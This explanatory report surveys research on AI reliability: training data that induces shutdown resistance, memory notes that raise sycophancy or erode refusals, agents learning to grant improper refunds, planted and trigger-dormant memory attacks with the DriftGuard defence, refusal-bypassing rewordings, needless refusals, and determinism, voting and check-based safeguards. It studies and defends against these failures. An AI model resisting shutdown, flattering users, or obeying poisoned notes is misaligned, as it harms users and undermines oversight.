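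To test how well people can predict such effects, Ye and colleagues built a program that searches for innocent-looking training data with side effects. It produced 6,575 small datasets, each encouraging one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. One dataset contained everyday questions and answers, but the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised. The program searched using a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested.

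The team showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 86 per cent.

About 67 per cent of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the human experts. This makes GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over them less impressive. When only the behaviour that the program had aimed for counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol was still clearly better, scoring 57 per cent to the experts' 21 per cent, but it missed many of the effects. Chance would have given 12.5 per cent. The program had selected the datasets partly for being hard to read, so ordinary training data may be easier to judge.

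Side effects also occur in commercial models whose developers were not looking for them. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and found behaviours in each that had been learned from training data and used in the wrong context, such as needless refusals. Rewording the prompts slightly usually made little difference. Ye and colleagues cite a more serious case at Anthropic, where training data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest. Anthropic found the problem only after releasing the model, without the list of eight possible behaviours that participants in Ye and colleagues' experiment could choose from.

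## Can stored notes change how an assistant or agent behaves?

A chatbot's weights may stay fixed for months while its notes about a user change every day. The software copies these notes into the prompt, where they influence the answer like any other text. A wrong note can therefore change the system's behaviour without any training, and can do so repeatedly because the software reuses it in later conversations. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that memory can become "silently authoritative" when a system reuses a passing remark as established knowledge.

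### How a preference can turn into a rule

In most memory systems, a language model reads a conversation and writes short notes on whatever seems worth keeping. Later it may merge notes or replace them with a summary. The software stores the result and, when the user returns, retrieves the notes that seem relevant and inserts them into the prompt. Some assistants insert every note instead, a simpler design that *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as increasingly common.

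A wrong association can enter at any of these steps. The model may write down a user's mistaken claim but not the reply that corrected it. A summary may drop an important condition. A search may retrieve a note about a different situation because the wording is similar, and the prompt may then present that note as an instruction.

Suppose a user is planning a trip from London to Edinburgh and mentions a mild preference. The table shows how the system's record of that preference might change as it summarises its own summaries.

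| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The user's remark | "I'd rather take the train this time, if it isn't much slower than flying." |
| First note | Prefers the train to flying if it isn't much slower. |
| First summary | Prefers trains to planes. |
| Second summary | Travels by train, not by plane. |

Months later the user has to be in Rome the next morning. An agent that follows the last note searches only for trains and reports that the journey is impossible. Each version plausibly shortens the one before, but the last is a rule the user never stated.

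This is an invented example of memory drift. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe the same mechanism, which they call semantic drift, but do not measure how often it happens. If each summary is made from the previous one and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the condition about speed, the condition has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten summaries (0.9 to the tenth power), because a later summary cannot restore what an earlier one dropped. If the software keeps the user's original words and summarises from those each time, the tenth summary still has a 90 per cent chance of including the condition.

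### Do assistants agree more with users they remember?

Language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether memory makes this worse. For each of 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral ones, they had language models write a conversation in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. They then asked five models the original question on its own, with the whole conversation, or with only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from the conversation.

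Bensal and colleagues measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the answer the misconception suggested. The table shows this percentage for GPT-5.2.

| What GPT-5.2 saw besides the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| The whole conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
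| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |

The first row is not zero, presumably because the model's answers vary between runs. On moral questions, notes had a much larger effect than the conversation they came from. The other models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6 per cent with the whole conversation to 40.2 per cent with Mem0's notes.

The notes seem to have caused this sycophancy mainly by leaving things out. Mem0, which produced the most sycophancy, also returned the fewest notes for each moral question, an average of 1.3 compared with 2.5 for MemOS and 3.8 for Zep. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, but a further experiment supports the explanation. When the assistant in the earlier conversation criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent with Zep, but only from 43.7 to 42.1 per cent with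 Mem0. Mem0's notes apparently recorded what the user believed and little of the assistant's objection. If the user then admitted the mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 dropped to 6.9 per cent.

Missing context was only one cause. Bensal and colleagues also found more sycophancy when they kept the content the same and only replaced the prompt designed for presenting a chat history with one designed for presenting memories. A model may give more weight to a statement if the prompt labels it as something to remember.

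Notes helped when the user had been right. On moral questions that a model had first answered wrongly, notes of a correct belief led it to the right answer 72 to 87 per cent of the time. The model followed the notes whether the user was right or wrong, so their effect on accuracy depends on how often users are right about the things they later ask about. The study doesn't show how often that is, because the researchers chose the misconceptions and the conversations were artificial. The moral questions also had only two options and answers on which most people agree, unlike many real moral questions.

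Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for a wider range of harm from notes. In 200 scenarios, a stored belief or personal attribute could sway an answer that should have been objective, and the median failure rate was 97 per cent. In another 200, a note from one part of the user's life could affect the answer to an unrelated request, for example when a note about schooling affected medical advice. The median failure rate for these was 53 per cent.

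The researchers used a search program that kept varying the notes and requests to find combinations that made models fail, then tested the most effective ones on other models. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often assistants fail in everyday use, but they do show that current models have the weakness, and the benchmark is useful for comparing models. It also includes 100 requests for which the notes are helpful, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring its memory. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the harmful scenarios, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful notes.

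In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company traced the problem to a combination of training changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence that memory increased flattery broadly.

It is also unclear whether memory contributes when someone develops delusional beliefs over months of talking to a chatbot. A system that stores the person's belief and leaves out the doubts the chatbot expressed could plausibly reinforce it, as happened with Mem0's notes on moral questions. But these experiments measured answers to single questions and did not follow users over time. A long conversation can also reinforce a belief without any stored notes. Researchers would need to compare similar users with memory switched on and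 off, or examine the notes in individual cases, to separate the effect of memory from the model's general tendency to agree.

### Can an agent learn bad habits from its own work?

Some agents keep notes about their past tasks so that they can reuse what worked. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term misevolution for cases where an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to harmful behaviour. They studied several ways this can happen, including changes to the weights, but their memory experiments did not change the weights.

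Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 ordinary software repairs three times and record the strategies that had helped. They then gave the model 160 requests to write malicious programs, first without the notes and then with them. Refusals fell from 159 (99.4 per cent) to 87 (54.4 per cent), while successful harmful answers rose from 1 (0.6 per cent) to 33 (20.6 per cent). The remaining 40 answers with notes were neither refusals nor successes, and could include irrelevant or incomplete programs.

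This is striking because nobody planted anything harmful in the notes. However, the instructions also differed. Without notes, the model received a one-line instruction to be a helpful coding assistant. With notes, it was also told to learn from previous successful tasks and use their strategies on the current one. Some of the change may come from this extra instruction, or from having a long prompt full of programming advice. A test with the same instructions and an equally long set of irrelevant notes would help to separate these causes.

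Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent six past experiences, three successful and three unsuccessful, along with each action's success rate. In one medical case, the records favoured reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the seven models tested behaved unsafely in 71.8 per cent of cases with these records and in none without memory. The researchers had designed the records to make a bad action look successful, so this is evidence that agents can follow misleading experience, but it doesn't show how often they will acquire such experience in ordinary use.

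To watch a habit develop, the team simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got worse. The logs recorded that it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating shortly before. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings. A developer who tested this agent at round 50 would have had little warning of the change.

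The experiment followed one agent and used ten test requests. A single answer therefore changes the unsafe rate by 10 percentage points, so some of the sudden change could be due to chance. The ratings may also have been unrealistic. Under the published prompt, the simulated customer gives high scores to a sales representative who lies about a product and low scores to one who tells the truth. Real customers sometimes reward bad service, but few would do so as consistently.

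### What happens when some of the notes are wrong?

Attackers can contaminate an agent's memory by placing misleading text where the agent will read and save it. Notes can also become misleading without an attacker, as when a customer rewards an agent for an improper refund. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that combines elements of both. The researchers wrote misleading notes, mixed them with correct ones, and then let the agent's own answers accumulate in memory.

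The benchmark has 108 questions covering 36 types of risk in seven areas: healthcare, mental health, finance, food safety, privacy, transport and customer service. Most of the misleading notes are largely accurate but leave out a warning or apply a conclusion too broadly. A note might say that a medicine relieves headaches without saying who should avoid it. Several notes may repeat the same flawed advice, which makes it look like a consensus. In another 83 tasks, agents use tools such as email. They have records of earlier jobs that seemed to go well but contained a mistake, such as sharing a document without checking who should see it.

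Each test has three rounds of related requests, and the software adds each answer to memory before the next round. In half the conditions, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers. A judge model labels an answer misled if it encourages the risk, gives harmful advice or fails to warn adequately.

The table shows the percentage of misled answers in the third round with biased feedback. The middle columns show the effect of telling the model to examine its notes critically, and of also giving it tools to correct notes and search the web.

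| Model | Questions, no defence | Questions, safety instructions | Questions, instructions and tools | Tool tasks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 94.4 | 94.3 | 82.4 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 84.4 | 72.3 | 41.7 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.1 | 53.7 | 26.9 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 84.3 | 76.9 | 91.5 |
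| GPT-5 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 46.0 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.0 | 64.0 | 35.0 | 87.5 |

Most of the harm on the questions was present from the start. Without any defence, the average was 76.2 per cent in the first round. By the third round, it had risen to 85.5 per cent with biased feedback but was 75.2 per cent without it. The misleading notes made the models steadily worse only when a user also rewarded the wrong behaviour.

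Memory did not cause all of the failures. Xie and colleagues tested three of the models on the same questions without notes. Notes raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro was misled in the first round from 27.3 to 67.0 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3-32B from 50.5 to 85.2 per cent. The rates without notes are high partly because the judge counts a missing warning as a failure.

On the tool tasks, the notes made almost no difference to the two models that the researchers also tested without them. In the third round, Qwen3-32B failed 89.2 per cent of the time both with and without notes, and Qwen3-Next-80B did slightly better with notes. These tasks seem to have been hard for the models to do safely even without notes, so the high failure rates in the last column are weak evidence of a memory problem.

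This also helps to explain why safety instructions made so little difference on the tool tasks. They lowered the average failure rate from 90.1 to 87.0 per cent on those tasks, compared with a fall from 85.5 to 69.6 per cent on the questions. An instruction to be sceptical of notes can't help much if the notes aren't causing the failures. Even on the questions, a general warning doesn't supply the fact that a misleading note has left out. The tools lowered the average failure rate on the questions to 49.9 per cent, probably in part because web search could supply missing facts. Xie and colleagues did not report whether the tools also led models to "correct" notes that were already right and useful.

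### How well do the remedies work?

Changing how the prompt describes the notes can reduce unsafe behaviour, and it adds little to the cost of running the agent. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision. Successful harmful answers fell from 33 to 21 out of 160, and refusals rose from 87 to 107. In the 40 short cases, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The agent was still often unsafe, and the reported results do not include the instruction's effect on ordinary coding work.

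Better notes may help more. Bensal and colleagues tried including the assistant's side of the conversation when writing notes, and storing a summary of the exchange instead of isolated facts. Both changes reduced sycophancy without making the system worse on separate tests of memory. The summary helped because it kept more context than isolated facts, although summarising repeatedly could still lose that context.

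Lam and colleagues propose a broader set of controls, the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework. It separates an agent's ordinary work from the process that changes its memory. The system checks each new note against trusted facts and existing notes before making it permanent, and controls who may read or change it. Recording where each note came from would help with these checks, since a remark by the user deserves different treatment from text on an unknown website. Lam and colleagues do not report an experiment showing how much harm SSGM prevents. They acknowledge that the checks would slow the system down and may also block useful changes to memory.

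The framework also lets old notes expire. It gives each note a relevance score between 0 and 1 and removes or archives the note when the score falls below a chosen threshold:

$$w = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

Here t is the time since the system last successfully retrieved the note, η sets how quickly notes fade and κ sets the shape of the decline. If η is 30 days, κ is 1 and the threshold is 0.2, a note expires after about 48 days without use. This would remove old travel plans, but also a note about an allergy that hadn't come up for two months. A wrong note that the system uses every week would never expire, because each use resets t to zero. Expiry therefore works best against stale notes and may not remove the harmful ones that influence an agent most often.

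Rollback restores an earlier version of the memory. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping such versions and marking those that have passed safety tests, but they did not measure the benefit. In their refund example, returning to round 50 would have removed the bad lesson along with anything useful the agent had learned since. Someone would first have to notice the problem, and rollback would not recover refunds already issued.

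### Finding the note that caused the trouble

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to identify harmful notes before an agent acts on them. They use "memory drift" for cases where a planted or misleading note changes what an agent does. This meaning is narrower than the gradual change in the train example. Their tests mostly involve deliberate attacks.

How suspicious a stored note looks does not reliably show whether it affects an agent's behavior. Even a routine-looking note can cause an agent to send a payment to the wrong place. To test a note's effect, DriftGuard's developers return the agent to the moment before an action, rewrite that note to remove any suspect instruction, and rerun the rest of the task. They record whether the next action changes, whether a successful attack disappears, whether a rule violation disappears, and whether a failed task now succeeds. Because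 agents' behavior varies between runs, the developers repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result for each effect.

Doing this for every note during normal use would be about 20 times slower than DriftGuard. Instead, Pan and colleagues train a small language model on the results to predict the probability of each effect before the agent acts. The note's risk score is the highest of the four:

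$$s = \max\,(p_{\text{action}},\ p_{\text{attack}},\ p_{\text{violation}},\ p_{\text{task}})$$

If the score reaches a threshold, a larger model rewrites the note to remove the harmful part and keep the rest. The table shows the results, in percentages, for one set of tasks under three kinds of attack.

| Kind of planted note | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With DriftGuard | Tasks completed, no defence | With DriftGuard |
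|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open instruction | 46.7 | 5.3 | 47.7 | 77.3 |
| Forged past experience | 48.3 | 4.2 | 38.3 | 75.1 |
| Dormant until a trigger | 77.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 56.1 |

On two other sets of tasks, DriftGuard also cut successful attacks by about three-quarters or more, but it improved task completion less. It added an average of 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 8.5 seconds for a language model that inspected the notes directly. These are the best measured results of any remedy discussed here, though they come from DriftGuard's own developers.

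The detector still raises many false alarms. On the hardest detection test, only about 4 per cent of notes caused drift when the agent used GPT-5.6 Luna. With the threshold set to flag 10 per cent of harmless notes, DriftGuard caught 55 per cent of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 notes, it would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 96. Rewriting a harmless note does less damage than deleting it, but task completion collapsed when Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that the system rewrote nearly everything. The improvements in the table come from tasks under attack, so they do not show how much rewriting would hurt performance for a user whose notes are sound.

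DriftGuard may also miss mistakes that several notes share. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one note at a time does not capture how notes interact. Suppose three notes all say that a customer who complains should get a refund. Rewriting any one leaves the other two unchanged, so the agent may still give the refund. The comparison would then record no effect for any of the three.

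## Would removing the randomness make these systems safe?

A deterministic system is much easier to debug. Suppose an assistant recommends a dangerous dose on 5 per cent of runs of one prompt, and a developer makes a change to stop this. If the assistant samples its answers, the developer needs 59 runs, all without the error, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is now below 5 per cent. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same prompt, one run shows whether the change worked for that prompt.

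Repeatable answers also help with testing and accountability. When an answer changes after a software update, the tester knows that the update caused the change. After an accident, an investigator can replay the recorded input and check whether the system produced the recorded answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against making determinism the norm, but accepts that developers need it for regression tests, audits and some kinds of training.

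Removing the randomness doesn't make the answer itself safe. If a deterministic system gives a harmful answer to a prompt, everyone who sends that prompt gets the same answer. An attacker who finds such a prompt can share it, knowing that it will work every time.

### The same question in other words

Determinism guarantees the same answer only when the input is exactly the same, and people rarely phrase a question identically. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, gave models several rewordings of each question under greedy decoding and measured the share of answers that matched the most common one. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, that share averaged 23.8 per cent.

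That figure is probably too pessimistic for most systems. Some of the disagreement was only about answer format, and a second table in the same paper gives the same model 29.6 per cent on arithmetic and 44 per cent on facts. The researchers also work for a company seeking a patent on the compression method they present as a remedy. Their most useful result is evidence against treating consistency as a goal in itself. When asked for the largest planet in ten different wordings, the original model gave answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and gave no answer more than twice. A compressed version was more consistent, but it answered six times that the largest planet is the sun.

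Rewording a question affects larger models less, but it still causes errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used a purpose-built program to reword questions that models had answered correctly. Each question was reworded several ways, and the models got many of them wrong in at least one version. The stronger models failed less often. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that wording affected results across model sizes and reasoning settings, and could change which model ranked first. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models got 97 to 99 per cent of law-school admission questions right whether they had no instructions, an expert role to play or a fixed answer format. The questions kept their original wording, so this shows that the models were robust to a different kind of change.

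Refusals depend on wording too. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study, two GPT-4-series models refused more than 94 per cent of the time, but about a third of the prompts they refused had at least one variation that they did not refuse. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced individual words in harmful prompts that Qwen3.5 models had refused. The 2-billion-parameter model then stopped refusing 19.5 per cent of the prompts, and the 27-billion-parameter model stopped refusing 7.6 per cent. The share of answers that a judge model classified as harmful rose by no more than 2.6 percentage points, so most of the answers that replaced a refusal were harmless.

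In Angell and colleagues' tests, a reworded prompt made Phi-4 far more likely to give a harmful answer. Chance can't explain the difference, because the tests compared probabilities rather than single answers, so fixing the random numbers would not remove it.

### Does a deterministic test hide the danger?

Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism is not enough to make a model safe and also hides dangerous behaviour from testers. Greedy decoding produces one answer per prompt. If that answer is safe, a tester records no risk, even if the model would give a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time under sampling. A user who asks for 16 sampled answers to that prompt has about a 15 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

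Their safety experiment uses collections of prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the single greedy answer was harmful, and the percentage for which at least one of eight sampled answers was harmful.

| Model | One greedy answer | Any of eight sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 | 75 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 55 |
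| Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 45 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13 | 40 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3 | 28 |

The share of risk that comes from prompts with a safe greedy answer is largest in the models that look safest under greedy decoding. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, that share is 81 per cent (26 of the 32 points).

It is unclear to what extent these numbers were measured rather than simulated, because the table's caption says "in our simulations" and the caption of another results table refers to "simulated values". The general pattern is real, though, since Angell and colleagues also measured far more harm in repeated sampling than in one greedy answer.

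A larger problem is that the comparison changes both the randomness and the number of attempts. If every prompt were equally risky, a 32 per cent chance of at least one harmful answer in eight would mean a chance of about 4.7 per cent per answer, below the 6 per cent for greedy decoding. The single-answer rate would be higher if the risk were concentrated in fewer prompts, but according to another caption in the paper, that rate is near zero for many models. A tester who sampled one answer per prompt would therefore also have missed much of the risk.

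The argument is strong against a developer who tests with greedy decoding and then releases a system that samples. It is weaker against one who tests and releases the same deterministic system, because users who send the exact prompts tested would never see the harmful answers that greedy decoding doesn't select. That developer still has to test many wordings, since users may get a different answer by rephrasing the question. The released system also has to be truly deterministic, because otherwise, when two options are nearly tied, a rounding difference can lead to the harmful answer.

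Joshi and colleagues also treat deterministic inference as if it meant greedy decoding. But SGLang's deterministic mode also works with sampling, so a tester can draw 1,000 answers from 1,000 seeds and later replay any of them exactly. Investigators can therefore repeat their results and still see the rare answers.

### Voting between runs

Variation lets a developer sample several different answers from one model. Differences among them may indicate uncertainty, and one of them may be a correct solution that greedy decoding missed.

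Sampling can also make each answer worse. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested Phi-4 on writing out tree-structured expressions and then reconstructing them. Accuracy fell from 35.7 per cent at temperature 0 to 13.9 per cent at temperature 1. Extra randomness is useful only if the developer can combine the answers in a way that more than makes up for this loss.

The simplest way is a majority vote. If each of five independent runs is right with probability p, and there are only two possible answers, the majority is right when at least three runs are:

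$$P(\text{majority right}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

With p at 70 per cent, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. With p at 40 per cent, it is right only 32 per cent of the time. Voting makes the more common answer win more often, which helps only if that answer is correct.

When there are more than two options, the correct answer can win with fewer than half of the votes. In the earlier example, two models each choose the correct option, A, 40 per cent of the time. With enough votes, A would win for the model whose errors scatter over three options, but B would win for the model that always makes the same mistake. Voting therefore works best when error-incoherence is high.

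Majority voting can lower accuracy even when a model's average success rate is above 50 per cent. Suppose a model always answers half of a set of two-option questions correctly and has a 40 per cent chance on each of the others. Its average accuracy is 70 per cent. Taking the majority answer from five runs leaves accuracy on the first half unchanged but lowers it to 32 per cent on the second, which brings the average down to 66 per cent. The runs are independent on any one question, but their errors are correlated across the whole set because the same questions are hard every time. Voting can't correct a mistake that recurs in every run, like GPT-5's misreading of "colleagues".

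Voting also has to happen before any irreversible action. If five runs of an agent can each make payments and one sends money to the wrong account, a later vote can't undo the payment. The software can instead collect a proposed action from each run and carry out only the one that wins the vote. A long task needs such a vote before every risky step, which takes several times as much computation, and any false information that an earlier step has put into the prompt will reach all the runs.

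### Using disagreement to detect invented answers

Language models sometimes invent an answer when they do not know the real one, and an invented answer is likely to change from run to run. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford used this in a 2024 *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, a measure that their group had introduced in 2023. The software samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing, with a language model judging whether each answer implies the other. If a share q of the answers falls into each group, the semantic entropy is

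$$H = -\sum_{\text{groups}} q \ln q$$

If nine of ten answers give 1648 as the date of a treaty, in various wordings, and one gives 1658, the entropy is 0.33. If the ten answers split evenly between five dates, the entropy is 1.61, and the software can warn the user or decline to answer. Without grouping by meaning, "in 1648" and "the year was 1648" would count as a disagreement.

The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten answers gave the same wrong date, the entropy would be zero. It also needs several answers to every question, so later work has looked for signals that require less computation. In 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes, which estimate the entropy from a model's internal activity while it writes a single answer. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) also works from one answer, looking for the stretch of words in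 which the model was least confident. Over 27 combinations of model family, temperature and seed, its average score was 78 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of sound answers from invented ones. That is useful for choosing answers to check by hand, but far too unreliable for deciding whether to allow an action.

### A guarantee that comes from noise

Added noise can also support a mathematical guarantee. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result for randomised smoothing in 2019, building on earlier work. They wanted to protect image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with changes too small for a person to notice.

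The method adds random noise to every pixel of an image x, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has a probability of at most p_B, then no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

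Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ at 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of a slightly changed image are distributed so similarly to those of the original that the most common label stays the same. But an R of 0.64 is a small distance. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly would alter each value by less than 0.002. The software also has to estimate p_A from samples, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Even when the guarantee holds, the label may be incorrect, because the guarantee covers only whether the label changes.

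Applying the idea to language is harder, because numerical noise can't be added directly to words. SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on whether the model complied. This works well against attacks that rely on a precise string of odd characters. Its guarantee assumes that changing a few characters breaks the attack, which may not hold for a harmful request reworded in ordinary English.

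### Deterministic checks around a variable model

Engineers can leave the model's randomness in place and put ordinary deterministic software around it. The software might restrict the format of the output. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest before sampling. A model restricted to "approve" or "refuse" will then never write anything else.

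The restriction guarantees that a finished answer has the right form, but not that its content is correct. A refund request may have a valid customer number and amount but be for the wrong customer. A narrow format can even cause a mistake if it has no option for cases where the model lacks information, so designers would do well to include one, such as "ask a person".

With rule checks, software compares each action an agent requests with fixed rules before carrying it out. It may allow the request, block it or pass it to a person. For example, a rule might block any refund above £100. As long as every request goes through the check and the agent can't edit the rules, no single refund will exceed the limit on any run. The rule would still allow ten refunds of £100 to the same customer, unless it also limited the total.

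Such checks can also make an agent more consistent. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes a study by Dhage of agents doing regulated tasks. Forcing the choice of tool and checking the final output had mixed effects on consistency. When the software also checked the format of the agent's plan before any tool ran, most configurations became fully reproducible.

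Mandl and colleagues propose a way of deciding where checks should go. Their October 2026 paper describes a controlled variation space, a bounded part of a process in which a model may work differently on every run. Nothing it produces there counts as official. Before the run, the designers choose which properties of a result y matter, written π(y), and fix a set of conditions C. An exit check then applies the rule

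$$\text{accept } y \iff \pi(y) \text{ satisfies } C$$

In their example, a coding agent has to make a payment system reject invalid bank account numbers. The seven conditions include passing the existing tests, adding no unapproved software libraries, and leaving the acceptance tests unchanged. One run meets all seven. Another works but uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects it. A third produces quite different code from the first but also passes, so the first and third are equivalent for the purposes of the process.

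The check guarantees that every accepted result meets the stated conditions, however the model arrived at it, but it does not cover properties that nobody listed. If the requirement does not mention account numbers in lower-case letters, one accepted version may allow them and another may reject them. The proposal is also entirely conceptual and includes no experiment showing how well designers would choose the conditions or what resources the checks would require.

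An imperfect check lets through more faulty results when the agent can keep trying. Suppose a check passes every sound result and catches 90 per cent of faulty ones, and the software reruns the agent until a result passes. If 20 per cent of the agent's results are faulty, about 2 per cent of the accepted ones will be faulty. If the task is so hard that 90 per cent are faulty, that share rises to about 47 per cent. A deterministic agent would submit the same rejected result each time, but a variable one may produce a different faulty result that the check misses. Designers can limit the number of attempts and involve a person after repeated rejections.

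Checking at the end is too late for an action that nobody can undo. Mandl and colleagues therefore want a strict check before any irreversible action whose result is easy to verify. If the result is hard to verify, they recommend human approval or not using a language model for that step. Some products already have similar restrictions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex needs approval for tool calls marked as destructive, and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can't approve its own changes.

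Some checks are themselves learned models, so they can have the same problem as the systems they check. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, a classifier model can decide whether to allow certain actions. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that models trained to filter unsafe text can change their verdict when someone paraphrases the text, although further training reduced this. Fixed rules, such as spending limits, don't have this weakness, but they only cover what someone has written down exactly.

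## Can a model, a result or a failure be reproduced later?

A developer may need to retrain a model, a researcher may want to repeat a published result, and an investigator may have to reconstruct a failure months after it happened. By the time they try, some of the original inputs and settings may have changed, and there may be no record of the originals. Without them, even deterministic software can't be relied on to reproduce the same output.

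### Training the same model again

A developer who has saved a model's weights can copy them exactly, so most people never need to repeat the training. Repeating it is useful for finding out what caused a behaviour, for example by training again without a suspect set of examples.

Randomness in training usually comes from the random starting weights and the shuffled order of the examples. Fixing the random seed reproduces both. The order matters because each example adjusts weights that earlier examples have already changed. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway to a target. Targets of 0 and then 1 leave the weight at 0.5, while targets of 1 and then 0 leave it at 0.25.

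Rounding can still make two training runs with the same seed differ, and the differences can grow because each step builds on the rounded results of the last. Repeating a run exactly therefore requires the same data in the same order, the same software and a fixed order of addition, which in practice usually means using the same kind of hardware.

These differences matter because separate runs often produce meaningfully different models, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

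Suppose a model has to recognise stop signs from two features. The first, x₁, is 1 if a sign is octagonal, and the second, x₂, is 1 if it is red. The model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the right score is 1 for a stop sign and 0 for anything else. If every sign in the training data is either both octagonal and red or neither, training only requires that the two weights add up to 1. Each step also changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between their random starting values, d = w₁ − w₂, never changes. The final weights are

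$$w_1 = \frac{1+d}{2} \qquad\qquad w_2 = \frac{1-d}{2}$$

If d is 0.8, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If d is −0.8, they are 0.1 and 0.9. Both models get every sign right on an ordinary test. But on a stop sign that has faded to white, the first model gives a score of 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real systems. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, 50 times from different random starting weights, and fine-tuned a larger classifier, BiT, 30 times. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between training runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

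| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

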